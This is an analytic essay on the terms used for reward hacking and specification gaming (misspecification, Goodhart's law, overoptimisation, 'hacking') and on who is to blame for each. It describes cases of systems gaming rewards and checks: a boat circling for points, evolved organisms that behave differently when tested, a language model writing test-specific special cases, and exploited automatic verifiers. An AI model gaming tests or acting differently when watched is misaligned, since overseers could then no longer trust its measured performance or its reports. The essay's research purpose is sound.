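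In one anecdote from the collection, two groups of researchers blamed each other. William Punch and his team used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and physicists supplied the formula for the energy. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model hadn't ruled that out. The physicists corrected the model, the search found an arrangement that broke a different law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Punch's team had the stronger argument about the cause, since the model was the search's only source of physics. But the physicists had presumably built it for plausible arrangements of atoms, and Punch's team was at least partly responsible for the decision to run an unrestricted search on it.

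### "Cheats" in the press

Journalists and bloggers who wrote about Krakovna's list in 2018 described the same entries in quite different ways. Simonite wrote of "algorithmic impishness", but also of "a communication problem between humans and machines", which gives both sides a part in the failure. Kotaku explained that such systems often "end up taking their directions literally", which is nearly the opposite of cheating. Boing Boing called the entries "cheats" and said some were so clever that it was almost impossible not to suspect "perverse motives", though it also described them as loopholes "in our thinking". A post on the blog Kottke was headlined *How AI Agents Cheat*.

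In the first example in the Kottke post, experimenters evolved neural networks to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. According to the evolutionary collection, the experimenters strictly alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every other item. The best networks had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their input. The experimenters solved the problem by shuffling the mushrooms.

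## What "misspecification" implies

The mushroom experimenters fixed their problem by changing the order of the food, which they had set themselves. "Misspecification" refers to failures in what the experimenters set up. Statisticians used the word long before AI researchers did, and they use it without accusing anyone.

### A word from statistics

A statistical model usually has adjustable numbers, called parameters. The model is correctly specified if some setting of the parameters matches the process that produced the data, and misspecified if none does. For example, someone who measures how far a dropped ball has fallen at each moment might assume that distance plotted against time is a straight line, and use the data to estimate the line's slope and starting point. This model is misspecified because a falling ball speeds up, which no straight line can match.

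White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what happens when people fit such a model anyway. In maximum likelihood estimation, a statistician picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. With a correctly specified model, the estimates normally approach the truth as data accumulate. With a misspecified one they generally still settle down, but on the best available approximation, as Shalizi explains in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of White's later book. Write g for the true distribution of the data and f_θ for the model with parameters θ. The estimates approach the θ that minimises

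D(g ‖ f_θ) = E_g[log g(x) − log f_θ(x)]

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average difference between an observation's log-probability under the true distribution and under the model. It is zero if the two distributions match exactly. If no setting of θ makes them match, the minimum is above zero and more data won't lower it. A million measurements of the ball would give a very precise estimate of the best-fitting line, but that line would still be wrong.

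Shalizi allows that some statistician may have written down a completely correct model of this kind, but thinks it would be stupid to assume that this is common. Calling a colleague's model misspecified is therefore hardly an insult. The usual measures of uncertainty are unreliable when the model is wrong, though, and White supplied replacements for them and tests for misspecification. Skipping the tests and reporting the usual error bars is careless, and worse than using a misspecified model.

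### From a poor fit to a mistake

In AI, a reward function is misspecified when it doesn't match what somebody wanted, whereas a statistical model is misspecified when it doesn't match a process in the world. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, go further and define misspecification as "a mistake made by the designer in implementing the task specification". The mistake produces a gap between what the designer intended and what they built.

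They use "specification" broadly, for the training data and the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Suppose a designer wants a system to ignore the possibility that people will interrupt it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learns a policy that ignores interruptions, but the closely related SARSA doesn't. A designer who picks SARSA has made a mistake in the ordinary sense, though a subtle one.

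"Mistake" fits another of their examples badly. Kenton and colleagues count the huge collections of web text used to train language models as misspecified data because they contain biases and falsehoods. But they explain that a designer may have to use an existing collection because gathering and checking so much text would cost too much. A developer who knows about the falsehoods, filters out some of them and trains on the remaining text has made a compromise.

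Their paper opens with a phrase from the management scholar Steven Kerr, who wrote in 1975 about organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. An updated version of his article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that judged how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the company paid too little and often kept quiet when it paid too much. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

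Kerr blames the people who set up such systems, as the word "folly" suggests, and generally describes those who respond to them as rational. Kerr suggests four causes, not all of them folly: managers like simple numbers, they reward what is easy to see, they sometimes put fairness or morality ahead of efficiency, and they are sometimes hypocrites. For instance, candidates for judge promise to be tough on crime, while in many places defence lawyers pay for much of their campaigns. In such cases, the people handing out the rewards may be getting exactly what they want, and then only the public account of their aims is misspecified. It can be similarly unclear whether a reward is misspecified when a company trains a recommendation system to maximise viewing time while professing concern for its users' well-being.

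### A gap without a blunder

Other researchers define misspecification without mentioning a mistake by the designer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't correspond to the designer's actual preferences. It defines reward hacking as getting a high reward by exploiting that gap. Misspecification is then the cause and reward hacking the resulting behaviour, so a writer can use both terms without contradiction.

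A reward can be misspecified without leading to reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulation in which a trained policy drives a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The intended task was to keep the average commute short, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Policies with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average because the many cars on the highway kept up their speed, but anyone in the stopped car would have been stuck. The reward function was the same in both cases, but a designer who tested it only on a small network would have found nothing wrong.

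Pan and colleagues sorted their nine faulty rewards into three types. Four gave the wrong weights to the right aims, and one of these did harm. Four replaced an aim with a different quantity, such as commuting time with speed, and three of these did harm. The last measured the right thing in only part of the road network, and it also led to a bad policy. Nine cases are too few to establish that wrong weights are the safer error.

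The researchers deliberately wrote all nine rewards badly, so a reward can be misspecified, as researchers use the word, without anyone having made a mistake. The word does imply that the reward differs from what someone wants, but it doesn't imply how that difference arose.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) attributes misspecification partly to users' false beliefs about the system and partly to their limited ability to predict what a reward will lead to. It defines a reward as misspecified when the resulting policy doesn't meet the user's expectations. By that definition, the highway reward would be acceptable for a small network and misspecified for a large one. This account also seems to fit what went wrong at OpenAI. The researchers knew the rule, since it was the game's own score, but they misjudged what behavior it would produce in training.

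### When a mistake is careless

People blame someone for an unintended harm if that person should have prevented it and could have. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn part of this judgement into a calculation. Suppose someone did a, and a bad outcome φ followed. For any alternative a′ that was available, first work out how much it would have lowered the chance of the outcome:

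δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

Then discount for the extra cost of the alternative. With c for cost, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

The overall degree is the highest value that any alternative gives. N is larger than the cost of every option, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse.

Their own example makes a good check on the formula. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. The alternative would have lowered the chance of Tom's death from 1 to 0, so δ is 1. But its cost is close to N, so the fraction is close to 0 and Bob is hardly to blame. (The paper's explanation of the formula swaps the two costs in places. With the costs swapped, Bob would come out fully to blame.)

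For the boat, let φ be a finished policy that scores well and doesn't race. The designer used the game's points without testing them. Suppose there were two alternatives. The designer could have spent two extra days on a trial run, watching the boat and looking for targets that reappear, or six extra days on a new reward for progress along the course. Let N be 10 days. The probabilities here are invented:

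| What designers could know | Chance of φ, untested points | Chance after a trial run | Chance with a new reward | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before such exploits were widely known | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0.032 |
| After they were widely known | 40% | 10% | 5% | 0.24 |

In the first row, the trial run gives 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032 and the new reward gives 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016, so the trial run sets the degree of blameworthiness. It does so again in the second row, where the trial run gives 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the new reward gives 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. The designer's action and the lagoon are the same in both rows, but blameworthiness is more than seven times higher in the second because a designer has better reason to expect trouble.

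The choice of N also matters. If the policy steered a real ferry, the time needed would be a poor excuse, and N might be 100 days. In the second row, the new reward would then give 0.35 × 0.94, or about 0.33, and the trial run about 0.29, so the designer would be most to blame for not writing a better reward. The number doesn't measure how bad the outcome is, though, so 0.24 for a burning boat in a video game is still a small matter.

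The hardest question is whose probabilities to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a doctor who is too lazy to read a drug's warnings about heart patients and prescribes it believing it is harmless. They would use the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading the warnings. Once Krakovna's list was circulating, a designer who had never looked at it was in a similar position. OpenAI's researchers belong somewhere between the two rows, because the company had already published on the general problem but they had no long public list of cases to consult.

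Designers may eventually be able to estimate these probabilities instead of guessing. *SimHack* (2026) is about predicting, before training starts, when detectable reward hacking will begin. It uses programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt mentions a function that will test the solution but doesn't include its code, so a model can write its own version of the function and pass. If such forecasts turn out to work, designers who don't run them will have less excuse for failing to anticipate reward hacking.

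### Nobody can write down everything

Hindsight can make almost any designer look negligent, because anyone who has watched the boat circle will be tempted to put the chance of circling near 100 percent. Krakovna's long list of exploits helps to show this effect of hindsight.

A designer who missed a particular loophole can convincingly argue that it was obvious only in hindsight. That defence is weaker for a designer who expected no loopholes at all, because the long list of surprising exploits also shows how common they are. A designer can have good reason to expect an exploit without knowing what it will be, much as a publisher expects misprints in a long book.

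*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) makes a more systematic case against blame, and uses the boat as an example. It compares a reward function to a contract. Suppose someone promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but the parties presumably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Economists and lawyers have long recognised that no one can write a contract that covers every contingency. The paper concludes that reward misspecification is likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". This is close to the statisticians' attitude, and the theorem that almost every proxy is hackable in the strict sense also suggests that misspecification is hard to avoid.

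They don't claim that all misspecification is innocent. They acknowledge that some of it comes from plain errors, which interest them less, and their reasons for incomplete rewards would excuse designers to very different degrees:

- The designer didn't think of a situation, and perhaps couldn't have.
- The designer decided that looking for further situations wasn't worth the effort.
- Nobody yet knows how to build the right reward for a learning system.
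- The designer meant to revise the reward after seeing what happened.

The third reason almost completely excuses the reward, but not necessarily the use of the system. The strength of the second depends on the effort saved and the harm risked, which the blameworthiness formula compares. The fourth is a good reason only if the designer looks at what happens, as OpenAI's researchers did.

The comparison with contracts is also limited when it comes to blame. A farmer who delivers rotten peas can't easily excuse it by pointing out that the contract never mentioned rot. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress, customs and courts supply the missing terms, and the farmer can understand them, which the boat couldn't. So a person who exploits an incomplete contract is often to blame for it, but if the boat's designer isn't to blame for what the boat did, nobody is.

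If gaps in a reward are unavoidable, nobody should blame a designer merely because a reward had one. But the designer should plan for gaps if they are predictable, by testing before release and monitoring afterwards. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that the goal is for systems to be robust to errors in their specification, and that getting this right will matter more as the stakes rise.

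Such a duty is hard to fulfil. In four of the nine cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the policy changed abruptly once the network was large enough, so extrapolating from earlier results would have given little warning. They proposed detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one. Watching the proxy score isn't enough either. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that three of the four kinds of flawed automatic checker used in training caused problems, none of which showed up in the proxy score. One checker tested whether the features cited in an explanation were sufficient for a decision. Late in training, an explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, so the list was trivially sufficient.

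*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a general reason for this, for language models that learn from automatically checked answers. If the checker is the only source of information about correctness, developers can't separate correct answers from exploits by analyzing their records, even if they record every prompt, answer, verdict and adjustment to the model. Different assumptions about which accepted answers are correct will fit the same records. Developers need an independent check, such as having people examine a sample of answers.

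Developers could add a second checker to the reward, but training would then optimise against that checker too. A blog post, *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), calls this "the same old problem", in which the policy maximises reward, as its developers trained it to do, but the reward still isn't the one they want. A developer who adds a checker to the reward has therefore improved the specification, but still has a duty to check the result by some other means.

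### When the reward was right

An agent can behave in unwanted ways even when its reward is correctly specified. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes several such cases. In one, an agent in a simulated world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a scripted partner always took the right route, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a partner that took a wrong route. The agent followed this one too and kept losing reward, even though it could observe its past rewards. The researchers concluded that "there was no reward misspecification", because the agent had only ever received reward for the right behaviour.

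Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in a new situation but its behaviour fits a goal other than the intended one. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally, and goal misgeneralisation can happen without a reward function. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknown quantities, where the model should ask for each value before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?"

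All of this could still be misspecification under the broad definition in Kenton and colleagues. One of their categories covers designers who fail to specify what a system should do in situations unlike its training. Zachary Kenton co-wrote both papers, so the word has both a broad and a narrow sense even within one researcher's work.

The narrow sense is clearer, but it can make designers look more innocent than they are. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. They trained it in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. The reward was correct, but the training episodes were too short, and training with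 100 steps solved the problem. The researchers chose short episodes to produce the failure, but a company that chose them for efficiency could have avoided the failure with a little more computing time, which would make it more blameworthy under the blameworthiness formula.

Longer or more varied training would not obviously have helped in the experiment Azarbal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, because the training and evaluation problems came from the same source. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each came with one incorrect test, which the model could pass only by writing a special case for it. They first told the model to pass the tests even if that took a special case, and it did so 28 percent of the time. They discarded the special-case answers, checked the rest with another model and partly by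 hand, and trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining honest answers, but left the instruction out of the training prompts.

After training, the model wrote special cases more often. When the researchers kept the instruction in the prompts, training on honest answers made special cases rarer, as one would expect. The likely explanation is that the instruction had led the model to write reasoning about passing the tests, even before honest answers, and training reinforced that reasoning along with the answers.

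The experiment used one kind of programming task, and the effect depended on the model. GPT-4.1, which already wrote special cases often, did so less often after the same training, though still more often than after training with the instruction kept in. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models exploit tests. Still, the result shows that a developer can't infer a faulty reward from an exploit alone. Someone who checked only the final answers in the training set would have found no special cases to remove, although the reasoning behind 32 percent of those answers stated an intention to pass the tests.

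## What "Goodhart's law" implies

With "Goodhart's law", a writer can describe an exploit without mentioning either a mistake or a misdeed. The phrase comes from monetary policy.

### Money, indicators and exam results

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for a more manageable target. Many chose the amount of money in the economy, which economists can measure in several ways. Charles Goodhart, for many years an adviser at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the measure that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure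 is placed upon ...".

The subject of that sentence is a regularity, which collapses under pressure, but the sentence leaves out who applies the pressure. Goodhart later identified two sets of actors. The people whose behaviour the target is meant to control usually have a reason to change that behaviour once the target exists. The authorities want to show that they have met their target, so they may also change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others.

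The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart did. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Campbell added that the indicator will also distort and corrupt the processes it is supposed to monitor, so his law describes the indicator as both corrupted and corrupting. The word "corruption" suggests that someone is doing the corrupting, and Campbell's examples include such people. In Texarkana, contractors paid according to children's gains on a test taught the children the answers to specific questions.

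The most widely quoted version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities. The sentence doesn't mention who makes the measure a target, so the change seems to happen by itself. Strathern's example is the 2.1, the second-highest class of British degree. The more students are expected to get one, the less it distinguishes between them, even if nobody cheats. The article describes audit as having "a life of its own", but it also points out that universities helped to originate such practices as well as being targets of them, so it spreads responsibility more widely than the quoted sentence does.

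### Choosing the heaviest melon

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. In the simplest, which they call "regressional", anyone who selects for a high score also selects for whatever error the score contains.

Suppose a gardener weighs a large crop of melons on unreliable scales and records each reading in hundreds of grams above or below the average melon. The true weights, in these units, follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The scales add independent noise with the same distribution, so they are right on average. The gardener picks a melon with a reading of 3, or 300 grams above average. How heavy should the gardener expect it to be?

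The true value and the noise add up to 3. They come from identical distributions, so neither is likely to have contributed more than the other, and the expected true value is 1.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for averages of zero is

E[true value | score] = score × Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(noise)]

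Here that is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. The melon has only about a 2 percent chance of really being 300 grams above average.

The missing 150 grams come from selection alone. The scales' errors average zero across the whole crop, but they average 1.5 among melons with a reading of 3. The gardener made no mistake in building the scales, and a melon can't game anything, so regressional Goodhart can occur without a mistaken designer or an opposing agent. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) models a benchmark score as ability plus independent noise, and calls the part of an improvement that is due to noise "pure gaming". That description would count half of this melon's apparent superiority as gaming.

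Selection may also explain part of what Goodhart saw. Each central bank chose the measure of money with the steadiest record, and a record can be steady partly by luck. The chosen measures would then have lost more steadiness afterwards than the others, even if nobody had reacted to the targets. But luck alone wouldn't have made them less steady than the measures the banks rejected, and it's unclear from Goodhart's brief account whether they were.

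### Mistakes and opponents

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches conditions unlike those in which people observed the relationship between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The designer may have fitted too simple a rule to too few observations, or the rule may be correct for everything anyone has observed but the world may work differently beyond that range. Neither case requires an opponent, and in both the designer's mistake is to rely on the proxy where nobody has checked it, which can be careless or reasonable.

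This fits the boat best. If points went with good racing among human players, that was partly because few people would spend a whole race circling in a lagoon. Training found behaviour that human players had rarely tried. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation for language models. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality largely determine the score.

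Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the system changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Someone who uses wind speed measurements to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government that notices that wedding ring sales predict births, and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying. They aren't opposing the policy, or even paying attention to it.

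It is less clear whether causal Goodhart requires a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant write that it requires no incorrect understanding, because the action itself changes the relationship, but they later trace it to misunderstood causes or a lack of foresight. Both can be right. The ring policy is a mistake, but a planner might know exactly how much the windmills will slow the wind and build them anyway because the extra electricity is still worth having.

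Only adversarial Goodhart requires an opponent by definition, meaning an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The hospital managers who counted trolleys as beds are another example. The designer has often made a mistake too, by not being wary enough, but not always. A government can expect some fraud and still decide that a reward is worthwhile.

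An opponent isn't necessarily a wrongdoer. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes electricity markets in which software sets prices by a known method. The owner of several power plants can schedule maintenance to move the price, as the energy company Enron legally did. Manheim adds that systems with several agents can also fail without malice, for instance when the agents' combined actions push the system into a state none of them anticipated.

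The boat could be an adversarial case only if it counts as an agent. If it does, the designers gave it a reason to collect points, and it resembles the cobra breeders. If training is only the designers' way of choosing among policies, the circling policy is more like one of the melons. Gao and colleagues define adversarial Goodhart as the policy "actively" manipulating the proxy, and thought their own language models weren't capable enough to do that.

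### Does a law excuse anyone?

Goodhart intended the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and says that other people turned it into a serious part of social science. But the word "law" can make it seem that nobody is to blame for choosing the target. Goodhart repeats a joke, attributed to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada, that is also an excuse: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

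Some researchers' wording supports the excuse. Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided". Manheim calls failures of optimisation "inevitable" because no model can fully represent a complicated system. The economist Robert Lucas made an argument similar to Goodhart's, known as the Lucas critique, which still allows forecasts if they account for how people will react to a policy. Steele finds Goodhart's law "somewhat more pessimistic" than the Lucas critique and suspects that Goodhart overstated the point for effect.

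Goodhart's original wording is milder than its reputation because it includes the words "tend to", which Strathern's version drops. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) attributes to Goodhart a version that also drops them, in which "a government" relies on a regularity and the regularity "will collapse". That version includes who chose the target, but Goodhart's own account is the safer guide to what he wrote.

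Goodhart's law is false as a universal claim. An unsigned blog post, *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013), gives hand-washing as a counterexample. Hand-washing was associated with less disease before governments began to require and teach it. There was no reason for this association to collapse afterwards, because washing removes germs whether or not a government requires it. The post therefore calls Goodhart's original wording "obviously false", which is too harsh because that wording describes a tendency.

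Some shortfall is unavoidable, and its size depends on the proxy. If the standard deviation of the scales' error were half as large, a melon with a reading of 300 grams above average would have an expected true weight of 240 grams above average. If it were twice as large, the expected true weight would be 60 grams above average. A shortfall doesn't have to mean harm. With the original scales, a reading of 400 grams above average implies an expected true weight of 200 grams above average, so the gardener still gains by choosing the melon with the highest reading, but gains less than the reading indicates.

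Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of heavy optimisation depends critically on how likely such errors are. Suppose the scales occasionally jam and show an enormous number, whichever melon is on them. The highest reading will then almost always come from a jam, and a gardener who picks that melon can expect it to be of ordinary weight. The paper calls the law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it does harm.

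*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a "benign" form. If the true value and the error are both normally distributed and the true value varies more than the error, the proxy becomes almost useless for ranking the very top scorers, but the expected true value keeps rising as the gardener sets a higher minimum score. The paper also constructs a strong case, in which the largest errors go with the lowest true values. If jammed scales overstated the weight of small melons by the most, choosing the highest readings would select the smallest melons.

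So a developer who knows the law still has to find out which case applies, and optimising is still a decision. People blame whoever drops a vase, even though its fall follows from a law of physics. The gardener isn't to blame for the missing 150 grams, but would be for charging customers by the reading, because anyone who knows how noisy the scales are can work out in advance how much to discount it. The law is a better excuse for someone who had no direct measure of the goal, expected a shortfall, and kept checking whether it was larger than expected.

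In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study AI systems with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes, such as whether a disease is cured. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system will produce a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and people can still get valuable results by limiting the system's capability by the right amount. If they are right, whoever applied so much capability to the imperfect objective is more to blame for a catastrophe than whoever wrote the objective.

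### "Overoptimisation"

Gao and colleagues called applying too much pressure to a proxy "overoptimisation". They studied reward models, which developers train to imitate human raters. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used these as proxies. One way they applied pressure was to have a language model write n answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest.

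They measured the pressure by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. For this best-of-n method, the score from the large reward model followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a gain of 1, which comes from picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives a gain of only 0.75. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

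Normally distributed noise can't fully explain the fall, because on its own it would never make the true value go down. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after it has stopped helping.

"Overoptimised", like "overcooked", implies that there was a right amount and that someone should have stopped sooner. Unlike "misspecified", it doesn't suggest that the proxy was wrong from the start, and the proxy was useful up to the peak. The word draws attention only to stopping, but a developer who passes the peak could also have built a better proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so pressure that was excessive for a small reward model could be fine for a bigger one.

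Some training methods adjust the language model directly on people's choices between answers, so there is no separate reward model to blame. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too, and that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described their results well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

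More recent work asks how much pressure a given proxy can bear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the achievable improvement to M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K, the limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In their idealised model, the improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, further pressure brings no improvement in this formula, and in practice it risks overoptimisation. More data raises the ceiling slowly. If the ceiling were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40 percent.

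They tested how the result depends on the amount of data, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve closely fitted the best improvement at each size, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Developers could use such a rule to decide in advance roughly how far to optimise, and would then find it harder to blame Goodhart's law if they went much further. But the preferences in these experiments came from a 70-billion-parameter model, so the results don't show how much optimisation is safe with human raters, who may prefer an answer that only looks right.

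## Whether hacking and gaming can be said of blind search

"Overoptimised" and "misspecified" describe what people did with a proxy, and ascribe nothing to the trained system. "Hack" and "game" are more awkward, because they seem to ascribe a good deal. The objection to using them for simple systems like the boat has four premises:

1. In ordinary use, people who hack or game something intend to get round a rule or its purpose.
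2. Blind search represents no rule.
3. The words therefore ascribe to blind search something it lacks.
4. Readers then draw false conclusions, for instance that the trained system wants reward.

The first premise is true of everyday speech, but researchers have partly separated the words from intention, as the formal definition of hackability shows. Technical fields often borrow a word and drop part of its meaning, as when a laptop is said to sleep without any suggestion that it is tired. So the objection applies mainly to readers who know only the everyday sense, and to researchers when they slip back into it.

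### One step of learning

A single step of learning is enough to check whether blind search represents a rule. Suppose the boat can only circle or race, for the same invented payoffs as before, 120 points and 100 points. A textbook method called the gradient bandit, a simple relative of the methods that train game players, stores a number H for each option, called its preference. The probability of circling is

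P(circle) = e^H(circle) / [e^H(circle) + e^H(race)]

Both preferences start at zero, so each option has a probability of one half. After each attempt the method compares the reward R with a baseline b, here 110, the average of the two payoffs. If the boat has just circled, the method computes

H(circle) ← H(circle) + α(R − b)[1 − P(circle)]

H(race) ← H(race) − α(R − b)P(race)

where α is the step size, here 0.1. The reward beat the baseline by 10, so α(R − b) is 1. The preference for circling rises to 0.5, the preference for racing falls to −0.5, and the probability of circling is now about 73 percent. If the boat had raced instead, the result would have been the same. Racing earns 10 points less than the baseline, so the method would have lowered the preference for racing and raised the other by the same amounts.

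The calculation doesn't represent the race or anyone's wish that the boat finish it. "Circle" and "race" are labels for the reader and could be replaced with A and B. The calculation includes the number that the scoring rule produced, but not the rule itself. If the designers had wanted a boat that circles, perhaps for a water show, the same payoffs would have led to the same 73 percent, and the designers would have got what they wanted. Whether this step is the start of an exploit therefore depends on what the designers wanted.

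That is true of the search, but a search can produce something more complex than itself. A network with millions of adjustable numbers could learn to represent a rule, and language models often correctly identify what their users meant. OpenAI did not report anything like this about the boat.

### As if it wanted points

The words "hack" and "game" might still fit blind search even if it represents no rule. People often attribute goals to a thing without assuming that it has a goal stored inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, in which one predicts a system's behavior by working out what it would do if it had certain beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them. Someone playing against a chess program takes this stance when they expect it to protect its queen. For Dennett, attributing beliefs and goals to a system is justified when doing so predicts its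 behavior well.

By that standard, "the boat wants points" is quite a good description. Someone who knew about the three targets could have predicted the circling by assuming that the boat wanted points, whereas assuming that it wanted to win the race would have led to the wrong prediction. But "hack" and "game" also imply that the boat is getting round a rule. This doesn't improve the prediction, because a boat that wants points would circle whether or not it knew it should be racing.

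A story from the collection of anecdotes about digital evolution is harder to classify. Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the inputs used in the test, so they passed, and they copied themselves quickly everywhere else. Thinking of them as evading a rule does help with prediction, since it suggests that they will behave differently when tested. Yet this search was as blind as the one that trained the boat. Mutants that happened to stop copying during the test survived, and no part of the process represented Ofria's rule or the reason for it. Someone who follows Dennett could say that the organisms gamed the test, while someone who thinks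 that gaming requires understanding could accept all the same facts about the experiment and deny it.

### Purposes in biology

Biologists face a similar problem when they talk about the strategies of plants and the interests of genes. Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two ways of talking like this. One treats an evolved organism as an agent whose traits serve a goal, such as survival or reproduction. The other treats natural selection itself as the agent, personified as Mother Nature, who chooses among variants. Okasha finds the first easier to justify, at least when an organism's traits work together towards a single goal.

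Applied to AI, this would favour saying that the trained boat, rather than the training process, pursues points. The boat's steering is at least organised around hitting targets. However, many organisms also adjust to circumstances during their lives, which a trained policy often doesn't do.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree: representing its surroundings, having goals, assigning expected values to possible actions, choosing between them, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva, which can't plan but can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, scores low on this profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand drifting in a current has none of these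 capacities, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

The boat would rank somewhere near the vacuum cleaner as an agent, and probably lower once its training had ended, because it would no longer be learning. But Chai and Railton say that more sophisticated agents have further capacities, including regulating themselves in light of norms and understanding other minds. People usually have those capacities in mind when they accuse someone of gaming a system. So one can call the boat a modest agent and still deny that it gamed anything.

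### Would it act differently?

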